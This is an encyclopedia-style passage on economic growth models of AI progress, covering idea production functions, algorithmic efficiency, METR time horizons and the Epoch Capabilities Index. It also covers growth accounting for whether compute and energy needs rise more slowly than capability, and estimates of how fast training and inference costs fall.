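# Economic models of AI-driven growth in which compute and energy needs rise more slowly than capability

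## Growth theory and the terms used to measure AI progress

Broadly, artificial intelligence improves because developers use more computing power, which takes more chips and electricity, and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models around the improvement in methods, and these models have become more relevant in practice now that AI systems do part of the research themselves. If methods improve fast enough, the computing power and energy needed for a given level of ability can fall year after year, even while the leading developers build larger data centres and the world's total use rises. The models' mathematics comes from the economics of long-run growth, while the measurements come from a newer and less exact field.

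### Growth rates and elasticities

AI quantities grow so fast that percentages become awkward, so economists often state growth rates in log points, as the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. A quantity that triples each year grows at 1.10 log points a year. When two quantities are multiplied, the growth rate of their product in log points is the sum of their growth rates. If a company triples both its stock of chips and its output per chip in a year, its total output rises by 2.20 log points, or a factor of nine.

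An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another while everything else stays fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. In a power function such as Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this property in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out the strength of whole feedback loops, in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI.

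The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer minimising costs uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A baker can switch largely to margarine when the price of butter rises, so the elasticity between the two is high. The elasticity between flour and oven time is low, because even with free flour the baker can make no more loaves than the oven can hold. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one only raises output towards a ceiling. At exactly one there is no ceiling, and each doubling of an input multiplies output by the same factor. Much of the disagreement over AI-driven growth is about how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other.

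### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the technology already reached. Most recent models of AI progress start from the one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of the philosopher Toby Ord, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

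Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for duplicated effort and the need to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace of discovery. The exponent β is greater than zero and represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is below one, a higher A still speeds up discovery in absolute terms, but less than proportionately.

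Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the numerator stays constant while the denominator keeps rising, so the growth rate falls. For example, if β is 1 and technology stands at 100 and rises by 10 units a year, it is growing at 10%. When technology reaches 200, the same researchers still add 10 units a year, but that is now 5% growth, and at 400 it is 2.5%. Technology keeps improving, but a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth.

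Steady growth therefore needs a growing L. For the fraction to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. According to Ord, Jones explained the long exponential rise in technology by saying that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing population supplied the ideas.

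Evidence from older industries supports a β well above zero. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that research productivity, the growth that a given research effort yields, falls across sectors. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this to mean that the elasticity of new discoveries to existing technology (1−β in the equation above) is well below one in sectors from agriculture to semiconductors, so stable growth has required ever more research effort.

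The researchers in the equation need not be human, however. If AI does the research, a higher A also means more research labour, and the central question for models of self-improvement is whether that feedback can outweigh β.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

In AI, "compute" means arithmetic operations, and it has three easily confused uses. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Inference compute is the number used to run the trained model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher. Experimental compute is the number used in trial runs that test a developer's research ideas. The same chips can often serve all three purposes, so a company that runs more automated researchers may have fewer chips left for those researchers' experiments.

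In most AI versions of the Jones equation, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If last year's methods needed three times as many operations as this year's to train an equally good model, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The gain usually includes the effect of better training data as well as better algorithms. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

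Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a developer with the same chips has three times the effective compute, and should get roughly the model that three times as many chips would have produced with the old methods. This assumes that an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor in small and very large training runs, which is contested.

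### METR's time horizon

Capability has no natural unit, unlike compute, which can be counted in operations. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure as the time horizon, the human task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

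To build it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve for that model:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The time horizon is the task length at which a model is equally likely to succeed or fail, 2^(a/b). GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In the same note, METR estimated that the long-run trend is one doubling every six to seven months.

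A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are more self-contained and easier to score by computer than most paid work, and they resemble what a new hire or outside contractor could do without knowing the project. Horizons can be very different outside software, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

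The time-horizon scale itself has problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They also note that 29% of the tasks lack valid human timings and use an expert's estimate instead. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure current models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

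The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The check did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the doubling time.

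METR has since tried to test models on less tidy tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where success takes judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. That weakness matters for any economic model in which AI takes over research, because research includes deciding what is worth testing.

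### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, starts from existing benchmarks instead. A single benchmark is informative only for a short period, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by way of the models they had in common, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Every model m gets a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is:

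score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models can share a scale even if they took none of the same tests, provided that other models link their tests. A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates models. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model must gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 points to do so on another test, WeirdML.

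The published version of this scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can inflate their scores by tuning models to particular benchmarks. A single number also hides variation across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding test and lower on one that uses images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the index leaves out speed and price.

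The two measures track each other fairly well. In the data of Ho and colleagues, capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Under this rule, linear growth on the index is exponential growth in the time horizon, and the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to a sixteenfold longer horizon. Suppose training compute grew tenfold over the same period. It would then have risen more slowly than the time horizon, but its growth could not be compared with growth on the ECI, because percentage growth is meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem by holding capability fixed and counting the operations needed to reach it. Ord sees this as an advantage of models in which A stands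 for efficiency, but also thinks that these models describe an explosion of efficiency and leave an explosion of intelligence still to be modelled.

### Where the models came from

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

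In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, expressed the idea as differential equations in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer hardware. Economists took up the idea much later. In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or become explosive. In 2023 Davidson presented an early formal, compute-based model of how quickly AI capabilities might take off. Several models since then have replaced L in the Jones equation with AI labour, defined as compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

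## Under what conditions compute and energy grow more slowly than capability

Models of AI research are meant to explain why algorithmic efficiency rises. The effect of that rise on compute and energy needs relative to capability is a separate accounting calculation, which is the same whether people or AI systems find the better methods.

### The growth accounting

Suppose that capability C depends on effective compute through a power function:

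C = (A·T)^ε

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and ε is the elasticity of capability to effective compute. If ε is 1, twice the effective compute gives twice the capability. If ε is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the effective compute. With g as a yearly growth rate in log points, the formula becomes a sum:

g_C = ε(g_A + g_T)

Compute grows more slowly than capability when g_C is larger than g_T. Substituting the sum for g_C and rearranging gives the condition:

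ε·g_A > (1 − ε)·g_T

With unchanged methods, capability would grow at ε·g_T. If ε is below one, this is (1 − ε)·g_T slower than compute, so capability grows faster than compute only if better methods add more than that difference. If ε is exactly one, any improvement in methods is enough. Equivalently, ε must exceed g_T/(g_A + g_T), the share of growth in effective compute that comes from physical compute.

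The energy used in a training run is the number of operations divided by the number of operations the chips perform per joule. Energy use therefore grows at g_T, the growth rate of operations, minus the growth rate of operations per joule. If chips become more efficient, energy use can grow more slowly than capability even where compute does not.

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, both close to common estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, then grows 13.5-fold a year. That is 2.60 log points, of which compute supplies 1.50 (about 58%) and algorithms supply 1.10 (about 42%).

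If ε is 1, capability also grows 13.5-fold a year, three times as fast as compute. If ε is 0.5, capability grows only 3.7-fold, which is slower than compute. Capability grows faster than compute only if ε is above 0.58. With ε at 0.5, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 4.5-fold a year for capability to keep pace with compute.

If operations per joule rise 1.4-fold a year, energy per frontier training run grows about 3.2-fold a year. With an ε of 0.5, capability grows 3.7-fold, faster than energy but not faster than compute. Capability outgrows energy when ε is above about 0.45, a lower threshold than for compute.

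Whether capability grows faster than its input also depends on whether the input is measured as spending or as physical compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold. If ε were 0.5, the unrounded figure would imply that capability grows 3.4-fold a year, faster than spending (2.5-fold) but slower than physical compute (3.75-fold).

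### Fixed-capability requirement, frontier requirement and total use

Discussions of whether AI needs less energy over time may refer to any of three quantities. The fixed-capability requirement is the compute or energy needed to reach or run a constant level of capability. The frontier requirement is the compute or energy used by the most capable models of the day. Total use is the compute or energy used for all training, experiments and everyday running of models.

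All three can change at different rates in the same year. Suppose that this year's most capable model takes 100 gigawatt-hours to train, and that the rates in the example above apply. A year later, methods are three times as efficient and chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per joule, so an equally capable model takes 24 gigawatt-hours. The new frontier model takes about 320. If ten other companies each train a model that matches last year's best, they use another 240 in total. The fixed-capability requirement has fallen by three-quarters, the frontier requirement has more than tripled, and total training energy has risen more than fivefold, not counting the energy used to run the models.

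The compute needed to reach a fixed capability does not depend on ε, because keeping C constant means keeping A·T constant. That compute therefore falls exactly as fast as A rises. The compute required for frontier models depends on how much developers choose to spend, and total compute use also depends on how many models they train and how much people use them.

A similar distinction applies to running models. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware gains of about 1.5-fold a year with inference efficiency gains of about threefold, and conclude that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual decline, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Energy per task could fall faster or more slowly than these dollar costs. They also warn that more advanced systems might need much more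 compute, and that much useful work might require those systems. In cyber-defence, for example, they argue that cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it.

Frontier training compute is currently growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. Frontier runs can outgrow supply for a while by taking longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips. That share can still rise, since Epoch AI believes that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier companies. It expects that the leading companies could capture a much larger share within a few years, after which the growth of their compute would depend more directly on world chip production.

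### How the capability scale changes the answer

The value of ε in this accounting depends on the units of capability. Percentage growth is meaningless on Epoch's index, the ECI, so Cunningham and colleagues use its exponential, e^ECI. The elasticity of e^ECI with respect to training compute is about 6.5, because models score about 6.5 points higher on the ECI for each one-unit increase in the natural log of compute.

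METR's time horizon gives a much lower value. Ho and colleagues estimated that their capability score, which underlies the ECI, rises by 0.168 for each log point of training compute when methods stay the same. They also found that one unit on this score corresponds to 3.69 log points of time horizon. Multiplying the two gives an ε of 0.62. Applied to the worked example, these figures lead to very different conclusions:

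| Capability scale | ε | Yearly gain when effective compute grows 13.5-fold | Comparison with compute, which grows 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | not constant | about 17 points | none, because the zero point is arbitrary |
| Time horizon | 0.62 | 5-fold | compute grows slightly more slowly |
| e^ECI | 6.5 | about 22 million-fold | compute grows far more slowly |

The two elasticities come from different regressions, so the rows do not convert exactly into one another. But the gap between 5-fold and 22 million-fold comes mostly from the difference in units, and the larger figure does not mean that models become 22 million times as useful each year.

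The time horizon at least has a practical meaning, but on that scale too, the data do not show whether ε is above or below the dividing line of 0.58. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to values of ε from 0.44 to 0.74.

Comparing growth rates directly avoids the need to know ε. On METR's long-run trend, time horizons double every six to seven months, or grow 3.3- to 4-fold a year, a little more slowly than frontier training compute. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compute and horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year, but horizon growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 while compute growth did not. The post uses a doubling time of 3.5 months for the faster trend, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Measured by time horizons, capability has therefore grown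 faster than compute recently, but probably not over the longer period.

On other scales, capability grows far more slowly than its inputs. In *Three Observations*, a 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If capability is the logarithm of effective compute, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability. Steady gains then require effective compute to grow exponentially, whether through more chips or better methods. The ECI has behaved roughly like this. Epoch AI reports that the frontier ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while compute has grown exponentially.

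The comparison can reverse again if capability is measured by the value of the work instead of the score. Let I be intelligence on Altman's logarithmic scale, so that I = ln(A·T), and suppose value grows exponentially with I, as e^(aI). This equals (A·T)^a, the power function from the start of the section with a in place of ε. If a is above 0.58, value outgrows compute in the worked example even though intelligence rises only linearly.

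Altman makes a stronger claim, that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". This would mean the elasticity of value to effective compute keeps rising. Once it passed one, value would outgrow compute even if methods stopped improving. Altman gives no measurements to support the claim. He concludes from it that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon, so value that outgrows its inputs could well increase the total use of chips and energy.

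Value can also rise with a logarithmic score and still fall behind compute. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, build a model in which AI capability is the logarithm of effective compute and determines σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work. With p as the price of AI work relative to human work, the share of spending that goes to AI is

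share = 1 / (1 + p^(σ − 1))

If AI costs a tenth as much as human work, its share is 24% when σ is 0.5, 50% when σ is 1 and 91% when σ is 2. The gain is large, but the share cannot exceed 100%. With the tentative parameter values that Narayanan and Pace suggest, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 would take 30 years of exponential growth in effective compute, while AI's share would rise less than fourfold. They acknowledge that the whole market might also expand, which their model leaves out.

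Genewein and colleagues leave open which scale to use for capability. They write that progress will be slow if linear gains in capability need exponentially growing effective compute, that capability will grow exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute, and that anything in between is possible. They see a hint of faster progress in the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that performance had sped up on many benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because scores on a single benchmark rise steeply in the middle of their range even when the underlying capability rises steadily. Genewein and colleagues also argue that economic inputs can grow more slowly than capability if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. In the accounting above, this follows if capability is proportional to effective compute, but not if it is logarithmic in effective compute.

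### Questions that need no agreed scale

Three questions about AI progress can be answered without choosing units: whether the requirement for a fixed level of capability falls, whether progress continues when compute growth slows, and whether progress accelerates when compute is fixed. The most important assumption behind the last two is that A can grow without T growing.

To tell whether the fixed-capability requirement falls, researchers only need to know when two models are equally capable. Models that tie on the ECI also tie on e^ECI or any other rescaling of it. They may not tie on a different set of tests, so the answer still depends on which abilities researchers count. The growth of A can depend on T here, since developers could discover better methods only by training ever larger models. But those methods must also work in the smaller runs that reach the old capability level. For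 the energy requirement to fall too, operations per joule must not decline faster than A rises.

There are reasons to expect compute growth to slow, so it matters in practice whether progress would continue. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips per run, but then the supply of chips would become the limit.

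Suppose that growth in training compute slows from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, while algorithmic efficiency still triples each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. Capability still rises on any scale that increases with effective compute, but if ε is 0.5, its growth slows from 3.7-fold to 2.7-fold a year. Capability grew more slowly than compute before the slowdown (3.7-fold against 4.5-fold) and grows faster than compute after it (2.7-fold against 2.5-fold). A slowdown in both can therefore leave compute growing more slowly than capability.

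This calculation assumes that A keeps growing at the same rate when growth in T slows. Suppose instead that efficiency gains come only with larger training runs, so that A always grows 0.73 log points for each log point of T, as in the original example. When compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency growth slows to about twofold and effective compute grows only 4.9-fold. If training compute is fixed, progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe another extreme case, C = min(A, T)·T, in which A can keep growing but adds nothing once it exceeds T. With T fixed, capability therefore cannot exceed T².

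Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would raise frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year with training compute fixed, compared with 0.55 units a year in total. The 0.3 estimate has a wide range, from 0.1 to 0.5, and assumes that algorithms bring equal gains at every scale of training, which is contested and which they did not have enough data to test. Progress at fixed training compute may also still require more chips, since researchers may have used a growing supply of experimental compute to find the better algorithms.

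Whether progress appears to accelerate with compute fixed can depend on the capability scale, because rescaling a score can make steady progress look like acceleration, or the reverse. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four capability metrics, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A rise in the growth rate of A does not depend on such a choice of scale.

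Any feedback from AI to research passes through capability, but its strength doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strongly better methods raise research effort by multiplying the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency by the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. If they replaced e^ECI with e^(ECI/10), the first elasticity would fall from 6.5 to 0.65. The second would rise tenfold, because each percentage gain on the new scale would represent ten times as many ECI points. The product would therefore stay the same.

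If compute is fixed, accelerating progress also requires stronger assumptions than continued progress does. A must be able to grow without T, the research that better AI adds must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and experiments must remain productive without more chips.

Evidence from companies whose compute is still growing can only partly test these assumptions. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. This suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth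 in compute, but Anthropic might not have seen the same speed-up if its compute had not grown.

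## How fast the computation needed for a given capability has fallen

The examples so far assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. That is a common estimate, but published estimates for language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, they usually infer it as a residual, the rise in capability that growing compute does not explain. Economists infer productivity in much the same way, from the output that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

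Researchers measure the fall in compute needed for a given capability in two main ways. They either choose a score and track the least training compute used to reach it over time, or fit a statistical model that predicts an AI system's capability from its compute and release date.

### Tracing the least compute for a fixed score

In the tracing method, a researcher picks a score, lists each AI model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score has fallen. The method requires no theory of how capability depends on compute.

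Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability fell among models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of 12 score levels. The median fall across these levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted more was 57-fold a year.

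Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Each trend line rests on only two to eight models, so one unusual model can skew it. The 30,000-fold line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, but the field had not advanced that much in a week. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to their own capability scores and got falls of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10. In an extreme case they describe, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which could be misread as progress of 240 million-fold a year.

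Undisclosed compute makes this worse. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good compute estimate. That model probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made that line less steep. The method also selects the lowest compute figure at each capability level, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a 200-fold fall per year because of a couple of faulty estimates.

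Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which large developers publish results with other benchmarks. Models did better on the published ones by 0.12 capability units, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A shift from training to inference compute may matter more. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. But it reasons at length before answering and generates so much more text that it costs more to run. Heavy users therefore save less than the training figures suggest.

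### Fitting a statistical model

Statistical models use every AI system with suitable data, not only those that set records. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted one to over a hundred image-recognition systems and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that doubling time as 4 to 25 months.

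In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation predicts a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + a / (N·q_N)^α + b / (D·q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, E is the loss that would remain however large N and D were, and a, b, α and β are constants. q_N and q_D represent how productively a developer uses parameters and data. In the equation, both grow exponentially with the calendar year. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to threefold.

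The standard estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. This estimate only runs to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later phase that produces today's reasoning models. The original 95% interval was equivalent to 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year, but a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5- and 64-fold.

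The equation also assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, gains from methods are counted as gains from data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods allow a developer to train on less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in one of the second.

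Some evidence suggests that the threefold figure is too high. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold methods constant, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too large. Progress would then be about 0.11 log points (12%) a year instead of 0.99 (nearly threefold). Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

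Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute within a single family of models, which a developer trains at several sizes with the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did so with METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. They rearranged the growth accounting from the previous section to give

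g_A = g_C/ε − g_T

One estimate, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, puts ε, the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute, at about 0.45. At that value, algorithmic efficiency grew 1.27 log points a year, or 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.9- to 37-fold. The result depends heavily on ε. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and ε is 0.62, the value that follows from the work of Ho and colleagues, the same calculation gives only 1.7-fold.

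Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold fall per year from their three Llama families. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and allowing for statistical error in each family widens the range to between 1- and 50-fold. Estimating the effect of compute from all models together lowered the result to between 2.7- and 3.5-fold. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Estimates from the same dataset therefore range from about 3-fold to 20-fold, depending on the method.

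### Catching up and advancing the frontier

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
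| Scher, 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |

Scher's figures are the highest partly because they measure catching up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier, or how much improved methods add to the best new models, is harder to measure because it requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment.

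Catching up is likely to be faster for several reasons. Once a capable model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its output (distillation). They also know the capability is possible and may have learned how the first developer achieved it. The first developer may have used far more compute than necessary because it wanted to reach the capability early. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that the result depended on two such models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57- to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. For one score level, Scher expected compute to fall 20-fold by September 2026 and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

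The catch-up rate is the right measure of how fast the computation needed for a fixed capability falls. A government could use it, for instance, to estimate how soon a small developer could afford to train a model as dangerous as today's best. Growth models should use the frontier rate, because a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. Using Scher's 60-fold figure in a growth model would overstate how fast A rises and could distort estimates of r, the returns to research.

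Anson Ho, who led both Ho studies in the table, reviewed these estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. This is higher than most of the formal estimates, partly because those estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, for which developers publish little compute data. One earlier analysis found that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Ho is more confident that the yearly gain is several-fold than in any particular number, because different methods all lead to that conclusion. A simple comparison also supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,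 which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Papers from the second half of 2026 still rely on these measurements. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites the 2024 study's rate of 0.99 log points a year.

### The price of running a model

Training is a one-off cost, so for a widely used model the cost of inference can matter more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the cheapest available price per token (a word or piece of a word), taken from archived web pages, by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. The token count matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per task. By Scher's calculation,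 the price per token at a fixed capability fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than the price per task.

The main analysis covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. For these, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price might not have fallen.

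A lower price can come from thinner profit margins, cheaper chips or better algorithms. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of running these close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided by the fall in hardware costs, which an earlier analysis had put at 30% a year. What remained was the contribution of algorithms:

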